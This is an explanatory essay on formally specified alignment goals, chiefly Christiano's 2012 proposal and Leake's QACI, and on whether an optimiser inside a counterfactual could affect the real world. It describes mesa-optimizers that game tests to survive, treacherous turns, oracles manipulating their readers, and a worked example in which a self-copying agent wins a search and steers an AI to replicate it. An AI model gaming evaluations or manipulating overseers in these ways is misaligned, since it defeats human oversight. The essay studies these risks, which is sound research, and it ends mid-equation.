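# Can an optimiser inside a formally specified counterfactual affect the real world?

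## Goals defined by a hypothetical situation, and the question they raise

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. One family of alignment proposals gives an AI a goal written as a mathematical expression. The expression describes a situation that never occurred, in which a chosen person has all the time and computing power they could want to work out what the AI should aim at. The AI's goal is whatever that person would conclude. The AI itself is real and acts on the real world.

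Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a proposal of this kind in 2012. Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the research organisation Orthogonal, later proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which defines a goal by how a past user would have answered a different question. In both proposals, the imagined person can run programs of almost any size, and the programs' output can become part of the goal. Some of these programs might be powerful searches with aims of their own. This raises the question of whether such a search could influence what the real AI does, even though the situation it runs in never happened.

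### Optimisers, utility functions and the trouble with lists

An optimiser is a process that searches through possible actions or outputs for ones that score highly by some measure. A chess engine is an optimiser whose measure is winning. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, prefer the term "optimisation" to "intelligence" because people hear "intelligence" as praise and expect other good qualities to come with it. Optimisation power, in their sense, is only the ability to reach a goal in many different environments. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips will be very good at getting paperclips made, but we can't infer from this that it will be honest or that it will ever stop trying to get more.

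The measure often takes the form of a utility function, a rule U that assigns a number U(w) to every possible world w, higher for better. An agent that is unsure where its actions lead picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

E[U | a] = Σ P(w | a) · U(w), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w | a) is the probability of world w if the agent takes action a. An action with nine chances in ten of a world worth 10 points, and one chance in ten of a world worth nothing, scores 9.

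Nobody can write U down as a table, because that would mean listing every possible world and giving each a value, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014). So U has to be a compact rule, and philosophers have not found one that would have acceptable results if enforced literally. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", which will return in fifty years and then permanently enforce, to the letter, whatever moral principles it receives. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each in an endless loop. If it is to minimise human suffering, the genie painlessly kills everyone. One person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires clash, so if the principle is to satisfy human desires, the easiest way may be to rewire people until they want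 only to lie on the ground. A list of rules fails when two rules conflict or a case comes up that no rule covers.

Muehlhauser and Helm present these thought experiments as intuition pumps, not as proof that no good formula exists. The experiments also concern a machine that takes a formula and maximises it, which is not how engineers make language models. A character in Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* objects that the AI people have now looks nothing like this old picture. Leake replies, through another character, that the AI which decides the future will pursue a coherent goal, whatever current systems are like. The importance of the proposals here depends on that contested forecast, though their logic does not.

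### Specifying the method instead of the answer

If people cannot state their values correctly, they might still be able to state a process that would find them. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Since present ideas of what is good are probably full of mistakes, he suggests that people "delegate some of the cognitive work" of choosing values to the superintelligence, which would be better at it than they are.

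Christiano gives the idea a compact form in *Indirect decision theory*, on the site Arbital. He supposes that his preferences do correspond to some utility function, but one with no simple description, and certainly none that he knows. So he defines it by reference to a judgement:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

He then offers a variant, U′(a), which scores actions instead of worlds. Worlds are huge, and judging one properly might require a person to become someone very different, whereas actions are "close to home". Christiano thinks the reflecting person would not have to foresee every consequence of every action. Their judgement only has to be as wise as the AI it guides, because a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate will not affect its choice. Other versions supply a single number that the AI tries to increase. Here, *returned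 value* means whatever comes out of the process, whether a number, a utility function or a scoring of actions.

An obvious objection is that this only moves the difficulty. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on Bostrom's book and Christiano's proposal, lists the decisions that remain: whose brain to model, from which period of the person's life, in what surroundings, and how long to let the person think. These are ethical decisions, though they look like engineering ones. The essay adds that people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about how long a simulation should run. Leake's partial answer is that the person who starts the process need not finish it. They can defer to others, or design a better process and hand over to that, so it is enough to find one person or small group who would do this reasonably well. The choice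 of person could still do harm, but Leake considers recognising somebody trustworthy a much smaller problem than knowing the right values.

Orthogonal doesn't want to state such a goal in plain English, although that would be easier. An AI's concepts shift as it learns and improves itself, so a goal that depends on how the AI understands the word "reflection" may mean something different a year later. Orthogonal therefore wants a purely mathematical goal such that an oracle with unlimited computing power, given that goal, would take desirable actions. The second task is to build an AI with limited computing power that pursues the same goal well enough. A mathematical expression that defines a goal in this way is a *formal specification*, and the real AI that estimates the expression's value and acts on it is the *outer AI*.

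The reflection is placed in a situation that did not occur, a *counterfactual*, mostly to allow more time for it. Leake expects somebody in the actual world to build a lethal AI before the philosophy is done. Inside the counterfactual, nobody else is racing to build AI, and the inhabitants can take as long as they like. Christiano, in *formalizing value extrapolation*, describes this as delegating the philosophical work "to someone on a more relaxed schedule". He does not regard the result as a finished answer to the alignment problem. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

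The *hypothetical researchers* are the people inside the counterfactual, who work out what the outer AI should aim at. There may be only one at the start, but Christiano expects that person to create colleagues before long.

### Defining, estimating and running

An early critic of Christiano's post called the scheme an attempt to outsource the problem to "nonexistent human-simulations running on nonexistent hardware", and said it made sense only for someone who already owned a fantastically powerful computer. The reply in the same discussion was that an AI can follow the utility function a program would output without running the program. It only has to reason about what the output is likely to be.

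The decimal digit of pi at position 10^100, for example, is a single fixed digit that no known method could calculate. Suppose a robot's goal is to paint a shed white if that digit is 0 and green otherwise. Nothing anyone knows about pi favours one digit over another at that position, so green is right with probability nine in ten, and the robot should paint the shed green. The robot has a definite goal and a sensible plan even though no machine has computed the digit.

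Defining a value means writing an expression that fixes it. Estimating the value means forming beliefs about it from the available evidence and reasoning. Running a program that computes the value means carrying out its steps on a physical machine, and a complete run would yield the exact value. A value can be defined without being estimated or computed, and it can be estimated without running the program.

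An estimate can also be accurate about one property of a quantity and useless for another. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. The prime number theorem, which describes how thinly primes are spread among large numbers, shows that about one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime, but we can only guess whether the count is odd or even. Christiano hopes that U can be estimated in a similar way. An AI that could not compute U exactly might still have good grounds to believe that U gives torture a low score, because people can already see this and the AI can reason at least as well as they can.

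A commenter on his post challenged this point. Suppose the specification replaces the brain data that identifies the person with a cryptographic hash of that data, a short fingerprint from which no practical method can recover the original. Because the definition may call for any amount of computation, it can include a brute-force search for the matching data, and so define the same person and the same U as before. Yet an AI that had only the formula could conclude nothing about torture, or about anything else that depends on the person. The reply was that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or just ask them. The commenter doubted that asking would help, since nobody can define "torture" formally. The exchange shows that a goal can have a definite value that an AI can't work out from the formula alone, and that a good estimate may have to draw on the world as well.

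Leake's dialogue makes the same point with a more everyday example. An expression calls for computing the whole history of the universe up to a certain room, to find out whether the boy in it is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. No computer could do that, but anyone who knows the boy can answer. Any uncertainty is in the mind of the person guessing, because the expression has one result whether or not anyone ever learns it.

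### "Nothing fundamentally"

The worry that a hypothetical program could affect the real world arose almost as soon as the proposals did. A commenter on Christiano's post warned that the imagined computer should not "hack its way out of the hypothetical" through the outer AI's thinking about it. This worry can look confused, because a program that occurs only inside a definition may never run on any machine and has no network connection or physical means of acting.

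The same phrase appears again in a comment under a diagram of QACI in *carado's shortform*, Leake's page of short posts on the Alignment Forum. The commenter asked what stops "QACI(expensive_computation())" from being an optimisation process that ends up trying to "hack its way out" into the real QACI. The notation refers to a feature of the proposal that lets a user inside the counterfactual answer with a piece of mathematics as well as with words or numbers. If the user answers with "whatever this enormous program outputs", expressed mathematically, the program's output becomes the answer.

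Leake replied, "nothing fundamentally, the user has to be careful what computation they invoke." A commenter then objected that being this careful seems to be a big part of having solved alignment, because a very powerful optimiser will be working to evaluate the result. Leake answered with some precautions, the simplest of which is never to run computations that take a lot of compute.

These proposals are attractive because they let people today leave the hardest questions to hypothetical researchers who have unlimited time. But if those researchers cannot safely use their computers until they know how to control a powerful optimiser, they face a version of the original problem inside the counterfactual, although they would have longer to work on it.

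"Hack its way out" could mean several things. The outer AI is supposed to act on what the hypothetical researchers decide, so the counterfactual is meant to have some influence on the world. This report uses *leak* more narrowly, for an effect on the real world that an optimiser selected, that arrives through the specification or its evaluation, and that the people who wrote the specification did not intend. If the researchers conclude after long thought that the AI should cure a disease, and it does, that is not a leak. If they make an algebra mistake and the AI does damage as a result, that is a disaster but still not a leak, because no optimiser selected the damage. It would be a leak if they ran a vast search for a good utility function, and the search returned one that looked fine to them but led the outer AI to build something the search had selected for.

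That last case involves an *inner optimiser*, which is the possibility the commenter on Leake's page had in mind. An *inner computation* is any program that the hypothetical researchers run or refer to in their answer. It is an inner optimiser if it searches for outputs that serve an aim of its own. Anything it finds that does the same is also an inner optimiser.

The outer AI could also cause leaks. It is designed to get a high score, and the hypothetical researchers may try to predict its behaviour before deciding what goal to give it. Their decision would then depend on the AI's choices, even though no signal passes between them. A commenter on Christiano's post warned that the AI might use this kind of dependence, which the commenter called "acausal control", to make the hypothetical human return a goal that is easy to maximise.

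Leaks might also come from *hostile hypotheses*. A formal specification has to identify a person, and the world that person lives in, by mathematical description alone. One way is to consider every world that a computer program could generate and give more weight to those with shorter programs, a weighting known as the universal prior. A character in Leake's dialogue asks what happens if the description fits "strange alien worlds" rather than this one, and Leake concedes that this is part of the problem. Inhabitants of some of those worlds might arrange the data around them to influence whoever uses the prior. The hypothetical researchers could then be careful about every program they run and still face an optimiser, because it came in with the description of their own world.

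## Two specifications built around a person with a computer

Whether a leak is possible depends on how a specification is built, especially on where a program's output can become part of the goal. Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI both rely on a person with a computer, but they identify the person differently and use the computer for different purposes.

### Christiano's person at a terminal

Christiano's specification has two main parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain. T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and as much time as its programs need. In the hypothetical situation, H uses T for as long as H likes and then returns a number. The outer AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

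To define H, researchers would first collect data about a real person, such as brain scans. H is the simplest model that explains the data, out of all those a brute-force search could try. Nobody could carry out this search, but the definition still determines its result, just as the definition of pi determines the distant digit.

One worry is that minds are so fragile that a small error in the model would produce something that behaves nothing like the person. Christiano later argued that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if slightly wrong models make badly wrong predictions, observations of the person will soon rule them out.

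*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what the model should include. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, so there is a reason to leave hunger out. But people's empathy seems to rest partly on their capacity to suffer, including from hunger, and that favours keeping it. Searching for the simplest model doesn't settle this, because someone still has to choose which data to collect and what sensations the simulated brain will receive in place of those from a body.

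T is easier to define. It could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a formal description of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. Christiano's main worry about T was that the person might accidentally start a program that never ends and hang the terminal, "with catastrophic consequences". A cut-off after, say, a million years of running time would catch ordinary mistakes, but he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily large computations eventually, so no fixed cut-off could apply to everything. A commenter suggested giving T a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish, but accepted that this would make it somewhat harder for the outer AI to reason about the returned number.

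Another reader pointed out that somebody shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would begin by making a very pleasant environment to work in. They would also create a community from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Critics doubted that this would go well, because the first person would have endless ways to procrastinate and would have to organise a whole society of simulated people while keeping everybody's values, including their own, from drifting. One commenter thought this "far too hard for one person". Under Christiano's proposal, the first person does seem to have to get through this stage largely unaided, since any helpers would be created during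 it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the brain model as producing a utility function, but in Christiano's account it produces only a number. This seems puzzling because the formula takes no input, so its value is already fixed and an AI can't raise it. The hypothetical researchers can solve this by including the AI in their calculation. They could finish by writing a program that models the real world, including the outer AI, and scores the resulting history between 0 and 1. If they return that score, the number will be high if the AI acts well and low if it acts badly. The AI doesn't know whether the number is high or low until it has decided what to do, so it can choose as if the number depended on its decision.

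Christiano hoped this would let the researchers control the AI in detail. For example, they could encourage it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. They could also watch the AI reasoning about them before they settled on a number.

In this construction, an arbitrary computation can enter at T, as soon as the person starts typing. Any program they run is an inner computation. Its output can affect the returned value by changing the person's mind when they read it, or the person can define the returned number as whatever some program computes. Reconstructing colleagues from simulated Earths would already be a vast inner computation, and the person might well run it before there was anyone else to check it.

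This specification met a modest standard that Christiano called the "not terrible" bar. He didn't think that was adequate for controlling AI, and he wrote elsewhere that you wouldn't want to run an AI with the values the specification defines. He liked the specification for its precision, which let people state their objections precisely too.

### How QACI finds a person

QACI refers to a real person in a real room, shortly before the AI starts, and defines what that person would have written if one file on their computer had been different. It doesn't use a model of a brain. The "interval" in its name is the time between the question and the answer. Leake and Persson give the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believe that most of the critical details are in place.

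In the real world, a computer generates a very large file of random data, which Leake calls the question blob (a blob is any string of bits). The user opens the file straight away. Its contents will look random, so the user will have nothing to answer. If the file instead held a readable question, the user would think about it for about a week and then save an answer in an agreed format. The operators start the AI when this period is over.

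The random file, which Leake compares to an incantation, serves as an address. A long enough random string is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that a formula searching all possible worlds for it should find this computer on this day. The AI can then study the person at that address directly.

The formula also needs an exact meaning for "the same world with a different file". Leake and Persson use a pair of programs, f and g. The program f takes a complete description of the world at one moment and splits it into the blob and everything else, and g puts the two back together. Suppose the whole world is the eight bits 10110010, with the blob in the third, fourth and fifth places. Then f returns the blob 110 and the remainder, which is 10, a gap, and 010. To describe the same world with the blob 001, g puts 001 in the gap and produces 10001010. For every blob of the right length, f must be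 able to recover both the blob that g inserted and the same remainder.

Once the remainder is fixed, g depends only on the blob. Leake and Persson call this function γ. If q is the random file, then γ(q) is the actual world and γ(q′) is the counterfactual world in which the file contains the question q′.

In a real universe, f would have to identify from the physics which part of a computer's memory holds the file. Countless pairs of programs could satisfy the rule, some in absurd ways. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to a pair if its programs are simple and fast, and if the worlds g builds have a past much like the original's. Without the condition on the past, g might alter the user as well as insert a new question.

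A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal suspected that if counterfactuals are weird, QACI will do something weird. Leake replied that the mathematics might define the wrong counterfactual but would not leave it undefined. That seems right, but it is only limited reassurance, because the outer AI would pursue a precisely defined wrong goal as hard as the right one.

### Signed answers and the order of events

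The formula has to find the answer as well, and nobody knows in advance what the answer will be. If any string of bits could count, the formula would favour whichever string was easiest to find. So the user's computer attaches a signature to the answer:

Sign(π, q′) = hash(π followed by q′), followed by π.

Here π is the content of the answer and q′ is the question. Because a hash looks random, a matching signature is very unlikely to occur by chance, so a string with one almost certainly comes from something that computed the signature on purpose.

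Leake and Persson use cryptography to make answers stand out from accidental strings, though one reader of their paper couldn't see any purpose in it. The signature doesn't prove who wrote an answer, because anyone who knows the question can compute the same hash. Leake and Persson also want the hash to require a lot of computation, and they hope eventually to define it so that f can't count as finding a signature that it calculated itself.

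Leake recognised that an AI launched some time after the question could fill the future with correctly signed answers of its own, so the formula gives more weight to moments soon after the question. A moment n computational steps later gets a weight proportional to 1/(n + 1)², which at 99 steps is one ten-thousandth of its starting value. If the weight halved at every step, it would shrink by a factor of about 6 × 10^29 over the same 99 steps. Later answers count for less, but their weight never reaches zero. Leake hopes the user's own answers will dominate because they come first. The open problems Leake lists include how to stop somebody from launching a hostile AI during the interval, before the user has finished.

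The interval also has to come before the outer AI starts, so that the formula refers to someone the AI has had no chance to influence. To arrange this, the operators save two large collections of data, called observations. They save μ1 before generating the random file, and μ2 after generating it but before starting the AI. μ1 might include a copy of Wikipedia, and μ2 would be much the same with newer content. The formula looks for the question in the future of μ1 and requires μ2 to come later than the question. Leake admits that the formula expresses this in a bit of a hacky way. The condition doesn't limit when the answer appears, so for that the formula relies on its preference for early moments.

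The observations also help distinguish this world from others that might contain the same random file. Leake has considered having them give the AI access to the whole internet, which it would treat as one fixed mathematical object and consult as needed. He expects security problems to rule this out.

### From answers to a score

The user's answer is a piece of text. A function called EvalMath interprets the text as mathematics in an agreed formal language and returns its value, or nothing if the text makes no sense. For example, it returns 3 for "1+2" and nothing for "hello". The formula keeps only answers whose value is a scoring function, a rule u that gives each possible action a number u(a) between 0 and 1.

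In simplified form, the score of an action is

Score(a) = Σ P(α) · L(ℓ | α) · Q(u | α, ℓ) · u(a), summed over all α, ℓ and u.

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is an action, written as a string of bits.
- α is a hypothesis about the world, covering both its initial state and its laws, and P(α) is the weight of that hypothesis.
- ℓ is one way of locating the random file and the two observations in that world, and L(ℓ | α) is its weight, which is higher for simpler and faster programs f and g.
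- Q(u | α, ℓ) is the share of the answers found there, by weight, that evaluate to the scoring function u.

The products of P and L needn't add up to 1, so the score is the expected value multiplied by a constant. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest.

Suppose that only two worlds matter, with combined weights P · L of 0.003 and 0.001. In the heavier world, which is the real one, the user's answer gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.4. In the other world, where the formula has picked out the wrong thing, the answer gives A 0.2 and B 1.0. Action A then totals 0.0029 and B totals 0.0022, so A wins. The mistaken location narrows A's lead but doesn't change which action wins.

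The shares Q add up to 1 in any world where the formula finds a usable answer, however faint. Leake wants this because an answer that depends on a long chain of reasoning may be hard to locate, and the real world should not lose influence for that reason. If the real world's answers in the example counted for only a thousandth as much, B would win. The drawback is that a world where the user never replied also counts in full if a stray or forged string happens to qualify.

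Leake and Persson might use a bargaining rule called Rose instead of a plain weighted sum. Rose, devised by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, would make it harder for some scoring functions to gain influence by threatening others.

### One question, two recursive calls

A week is very little time to work out what a powerful AI should do, so QACI lets an answer refer to further questions. EvalMath passes the answer everything required to describe another interval, including the world-hypothesis α and the location γ of the random file. The user can therefore write an expression whose value is the answer they would have given to another question.

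Suppose the interval begins on a Monday. At the top level, the formula replaces the random file with a fixed text such as "return a good scoring of actions". The user opens it, realises that this is a counterfactual, and spends the week listing ways in which a scoring function could go wrong. By the end of the week they still don't have a good function, so they save an expression defined as the value of their answer to the question q′1. They write q′1 themselves and include their list and some advice on what to try next.

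This is the first recursive call. The formula evaluates it by starting again from the same Monday, with q′1 in the file. The user who opens the file has no memory of the earlier week, since it never happened in this version of events, and knows only what is in the notes. They spend their week turning the list into a draft scoring function and find a gap in it. They then save an expression that refers to their answer to q′2, a question containing the draft and a description of the gap.

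In the second recursive call, the file contains q′2 on that same Monday. The user works out the missing part and saves a complete scoring function u, with no further calls. EvalMath evaluates this answer to u. The answers to q′1 and the original question were defined to have the same value, so the formula receives u at the top level and uses it to score the outer AI's actions. Three weeks of thought went into u, each a different version of the same calendar week.

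The notes have to fit into the file, but a one-gigabyte file can hold about a billion letters. The notes can include software as well as text.

An accident in any one week could break a long chain of calls. The user might be hit by a truck, or spill coffee on the keyboard and save nonsense. Leake proposes that the user arrange the calls as a large branching network, so that later versions of the user could notice a missing or garbled answer and continue with the others.

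Commenters have compared QACI to HCH, an earlier idea of Christiano's. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise model so far of a person's enlightened judgement, though "a pretty problematic model". A person in HCH can read the machine's reply before answering, but a QACI user can see the result of a call only in a later question, because calls have an effect only through the saved answer.

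The calls also create a logical problem. Suppose the user answers a yes-or-no question with "the opposite of whatever I answer to this question". Neither yes nor no is then a consistent value. A commenter connected this kind of case with Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The commenter argued that the user's language must therefore be weaker than the language of the specification, so the user can't write an expression that means QACI itself. One repair is a series of versions of QACI, in which each version can call only the ones below it. The three weeks described above would still work, since they need only three levels, but calls of unlimited depth would require some further construction.

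### Where a computation can enter QACI

An arbitrary computation enters QACI at EvalMath, when the formula evaluates the user's saved answer. The user has only an ordinary computer during the week, but their answer can be an expression for the output of an enormous program. The formula evaluates that expression just as it evaluates "1+2" to 3. Leake describes this as giving the user a mathematical oracle.

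The user can use the oracle in two ways. They can put the program's output into the next question, so that a later version of the user finds it in the file on Monday morning and can study it. Or they can make the output the final answer, so that the scoring function is whatever function the search selects. That function can go straight to the outer AI without anyone looking at it, in which case the only human check is the one the user made when writing the search.

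Christiano's person can try a small program, read the result and decide whether to run a bigger one, all in a single sitting. The QACI user has to commit to each large computation before seeing any of its output. They can still proceed in stages, but each stage takes a whole recursive call, and the next version of the user learns about earlier versions only from the notes and the output.

### An AI that acts once

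Leake calls the outer AI in QACI a one-shot AI. It receives the definition of the score, returns a single action that it expects to score well, and halts. The operators decide beforehand what counts as an action, such as a Linux command that they would then execute.

Leake expects the single command to build and start a second, better AI, which would go on acting in the world. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, makes the related point that a single decision is enough if the AI can decide to run again with different inputs. The designers then have less to solve in advance, because they can leave the counterfactual user to work out how an agent should reason about a world that contains it and which decision theory it should follow.

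Leake and Persson considered having the user return a utility function over worlds instead of a scoring of actions. They saw no advantage in it, and thought it wouldn't make QACI any easier for the AI to guess. With a scoring of actions, the AI's goal covers only how its output scores. Nothing in that goal discourages damage by other routes, so the operators must seal off every route except the output.

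A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that an AI under these constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. The commenter would prefer a system that its operators can turn up gradually, and only as far as necessary. The one-shot design seems to rule this out, because the operators can inspect only one action before a successor takes over.

In a story Leake wrote to illustrate the plan, the successor very carefully hacks the internet and takes over the world to get more data and computing power. Only then does it work out its goal in detail. A reader asked why it would be careful when it doesn't yet know what it values. Leake answered that it could already guess that the user would strongly dislike it causing damage. This answer requires the AI to make good guesses about people before it is powerful enough to do serious harm. Leake concedes that alignment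 might come only eventually, but hopes there are ways to test the AI's guesses before releasing it.

### QACI by 2026

When Leake and colleagues founded Orthogonal, QACI was its foremost agenda, and Orthogonal expected significant progress on ambitious alignment within "months to years". In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Leake, posting as carado (2023), called QACI the best candidate for a formal goal. Leake and Persson's mathematics covers that goal but not the AI that would pursue it. Leake has avoided discussing the AI's design in public because other people might misuse it.

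Leake later mentioned a possible "QACI 2", which would drop the random file and identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. As of April 2026, there was no sign of it among Leake's posts on the forum LessWrong. One post there calls malignancy in the prior (the problem of hostile hypotheses) "a strong crux of the goal-design part of alignment".

The programme has probably stalled, though neither Leake nor Orthogonal seems to have announced its end. In March 2026, Leake's profile still listed the title of co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal. The organisation's donation page was also still up, and Leake wrote there of hoping to run a fellowship, if the money came in, for people who wanted to work on the agenda.

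## The argument that an inner computation can reach the world

When Leake conceded that "nothing fundamentally" stops an expensive program inside QACI from affecting the real goal, neither side of the exchange spelled out how it would happen. Five things have to be true at once:

1. The outer AI acts on the returned value.
2. The returned value depends on the output of an inner computation.
3. The inner computation is an optimiser, or finds one, and this optimiser models where its output goes.
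4. Some returned values serve the optimiser's aims better than others.
5. Nothing between the optimiser's output and the returned value removes the effect that the optimiser selected.

If all five premises are true, there is a leak, because the optimiser can pick an output based on what the outer AI will do with it, and the outer AI then does it. If any premise is false, this route fails. Premises 1 and 2 follow fairly directly from how the two specifications work, so most of the disagreement is about the other three.

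### Acting through somebody else

A hypothetical program has no means of acting, but it can still affect the world because the outer AI acts for it. Suppose a weak chess player could always work out what the world champion would play, and played it. The player would beat everyone at the local club, and the champion's skill would decide the games even if the champion never heard of them. In the same way, if the returned value is whatever a certain program would output, an AI that pursues the returned value carries out that program's choice.

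Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe the same pattern in language models, which they treat as predictors of what text would appear in a given situation. Someone could ask a very capable predictor for the alignment research that people will post online in 2050. Powerful AIs with malign aims may exist by then, and the most accurate prediction could be a document that one of them would write. The predictor would have no aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never do something like turn the world into a supercomputer unless it was predicting an agent that would.

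They also answer a more careful version of the objection, that an imitation can only be as clever as the imitator. They say you probably shouldn't trust a human who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, or an AI of roughly human ability doing the same, because a hostile plan can do harm even if the imitation is poor.

In QACI, nothing in the outer AI's goal would make it hold back. Leake says explicitly that the AI tries to output a solution that scores highly under the mathematics, not "a solution we like". A participant in the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* told the hypothetical researchers, in effect, "You are living in its goal definition". The AI will pursue whatever they decide, so premise 1 is true by design. However, the outer AI acts on its estimate of the returned value, and that estimate may miss what the optimiser selected. The worked example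 below shows how much difference this makes.

Premise 2 is true whether the researchers make a program's output the returned value or only read it and change their minds. In the second case, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warn in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that the reader's judgement may not be much protection. They expect most Oracles, meaning AIs that can only answer questions, to have a motive to choose answers that manipulate the people reading them, because this would give the Oracles more power over events.

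A commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly feared that the imagined computer might alter the person using it to make something easier to explain. The reply was that the specification needs only a Turing machine. This settles the matter for the machine itself, which has no aims, but not for the programs the person chooses to run. The commenter accepted the reply but pointed out that it assumes people with infinite resources would work out how to build a safe Oracle without first accidentally creating an unfriendly AI.

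### Which programs meet the premises

Most programs are harmless in this respect. If the researchers computed the digit of pi at position 10^100, no part of the calculation could prefer one digit to another. The calculation would be enormous, but size alone doesn't satisfy premise 3.

A search for a proof is nearly as safe. The simplest kind goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks each one against the rules of logic, and stops at the first valid proof of the chosen statement. The statement and the rules alone determine which proof it finds. If the researchers then use only the fact that the statement is true, nothing else about the proof can influence them. They can still go wrong by choosing the wrong statement to prove, such as a theorem that a program is "safe" which defines safety badly.

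A search over programs is very similar to the proof search. It runs every program on a test, in order of length, and keeps the one with the best score. The search procedure has no more information about its surroundings than the proof search has. But nothing more is needed from a proof once the checker accepts it, whereas the researchers will run the winning program on new inputs, where the test didn't determine its behaviour. Some programs are also agents. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn that whenever a search covers a space rich enough to contain agents, "we have to worry about the space itself doing optimization".

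They expect this because the best way to solve a hard problem is often to hand it to a search. For example, it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system. If the problem is hard enough, the search may find another searcher, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Its aim has to be useful for the original task, at least on the cases the search checks, but it can differ from the aim of the original search. Evolution, for instance, selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. Some people have come to understand evolution and manipulate it.

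A mesa-optimizer might also become aware of the search that is testing it. It could then do well on the test purely to survive, while looking for signs that the test is over. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an agent stops pretending.

The simulated Earths from which Christiano's person might recruit colleagues are another case. Their inhabitants have aims, even though a simulation is not a search, and they may build AIs that have aims too. Some of them might guess that an outsider is watching and work out what the outsider wants to take from the simulation.

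| Inner computation | Does it model where its output goes? (premise 3) | Does it prefer some returned values? (premise 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A distant digit of pi | No | No |
| A search for a proof of a fixed statement | No | No |
| A search for the best-scoring program | The search doesn't, but the winner might | Depends on the winner |
| A simulation of a world like Earth | Some inhabitants might | Depends on the inhabitants |
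| An agent with aims about the real world | Yes, if it is capable enough | Yes |

People disagree about how easily a capable program ends up in the bottom row. *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces* argues that an oracle has "no preferences over the real-world", because it deals only with its model. The paper conjectures that such an oracle would do nothing unsafe even if asked for a zero-day exploit (an attack through a software flaw unknown to the software's makers). The oracle might send requests to Wikipedia while it worked, but it would look for the flaw in its model, not in the real Wikipedia.

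This contradicts Armstrong and O'Rourke's expectation about most Oracles, but the two claims could each be true of different programs. Researchers who write an oracle themselves and understand every part can leave out any preference about the world, but if they find one by searching for high scores, they know only how it answered the test questions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* starts from the second case, where an oracle trained on past data could have learned any of several policies that fit the data equally well but would behave differently on new questions. The post attributes the safety of the better policies to "consequence-blindness", which means roughly that the oracle doesn't choose answers for their effects. The digit of pi and the proof search are blind in this way, but a high test score can't establish that a program found by search is too.

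Premise 4 also excludes some programs that are clearly agents. An agent that aims only at a high test score has nothing to gain once the test is over, and one that cares only about its simulated surroundings may be indifferent to what the outer AI does. The dangerous case is an agent that cares about the real world, or any world it can affect, and is still willing to act when it suspects it is hypothetical.

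### A search for a program that judges well

Researchers with unlimited computing power would be tempted to use it for this kind of search. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about a related scheme of Christiano's, in which many simulated copies of a person divide up a problem. The person has to know how to divide it without starting malign subcomputations, and could easily try a brute-force search that goes wrong.

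Suppose researchers want a program that can judge actions ethically. They write 1,000 moral problems, and a panel agrees on an answer to each. They search all programs up to a certain length for the one that matches the panel most often. They set the length limit low enough to exclude programs that just store the 1,000 answers, since such a program would match the panel every time but be useless on any other problem.

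The panel is careful, but it gets 100 of the 1,000 problems wrong. A program that reasons honestly and always reaches the right answer disagrees with the panel on those 100 and scores 0.90. Another program is an agent that aims to have as many copies of itself as possible. It works out from the problems that humans wrote them as a test and will probably use the winner. So it predicts the panel's answers, including most of the mistakes, and wins with 950 matches and a score of 0.95.

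These numbers are invented, and the example's assumption that the agent scores highest might well be false. A program with no aims could also imitate the panel, and it might score as high or higher. Demski and Garrabrant say only that powerful, misaligned mesa-optimizers "appear to be a real possibility", at least with enough processing power. But the researchers in these specifications do have enough processing power, and an honest program can't win this test even if the agent loses.

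The QACI user now saves an answer that defines the scoring function as the winning program's verdict on each action. EvalMath evaluates this, and the formula passes the result to the outer AI. Suppose the AI is choosing between two commands. Command A starts a cautious successor that works on medical research. Command B starts a successor that copies the winning program onto every computer it can reach. The two kinds of program would score them like this:

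| | Command A | Command B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Agent | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The agent no longer has any reason to please the panel, because these are not test problems. If the outer AI knows that the agent won, it issues command B, even though it has not malfunctioned and nobody has tampered with it.

In practice, the outer AI couldn't run the search and would have to guess who won. Let p be the probability it gives to the agent. The expected scores are then

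Score(A) = 0.85(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.85 − 0.65p

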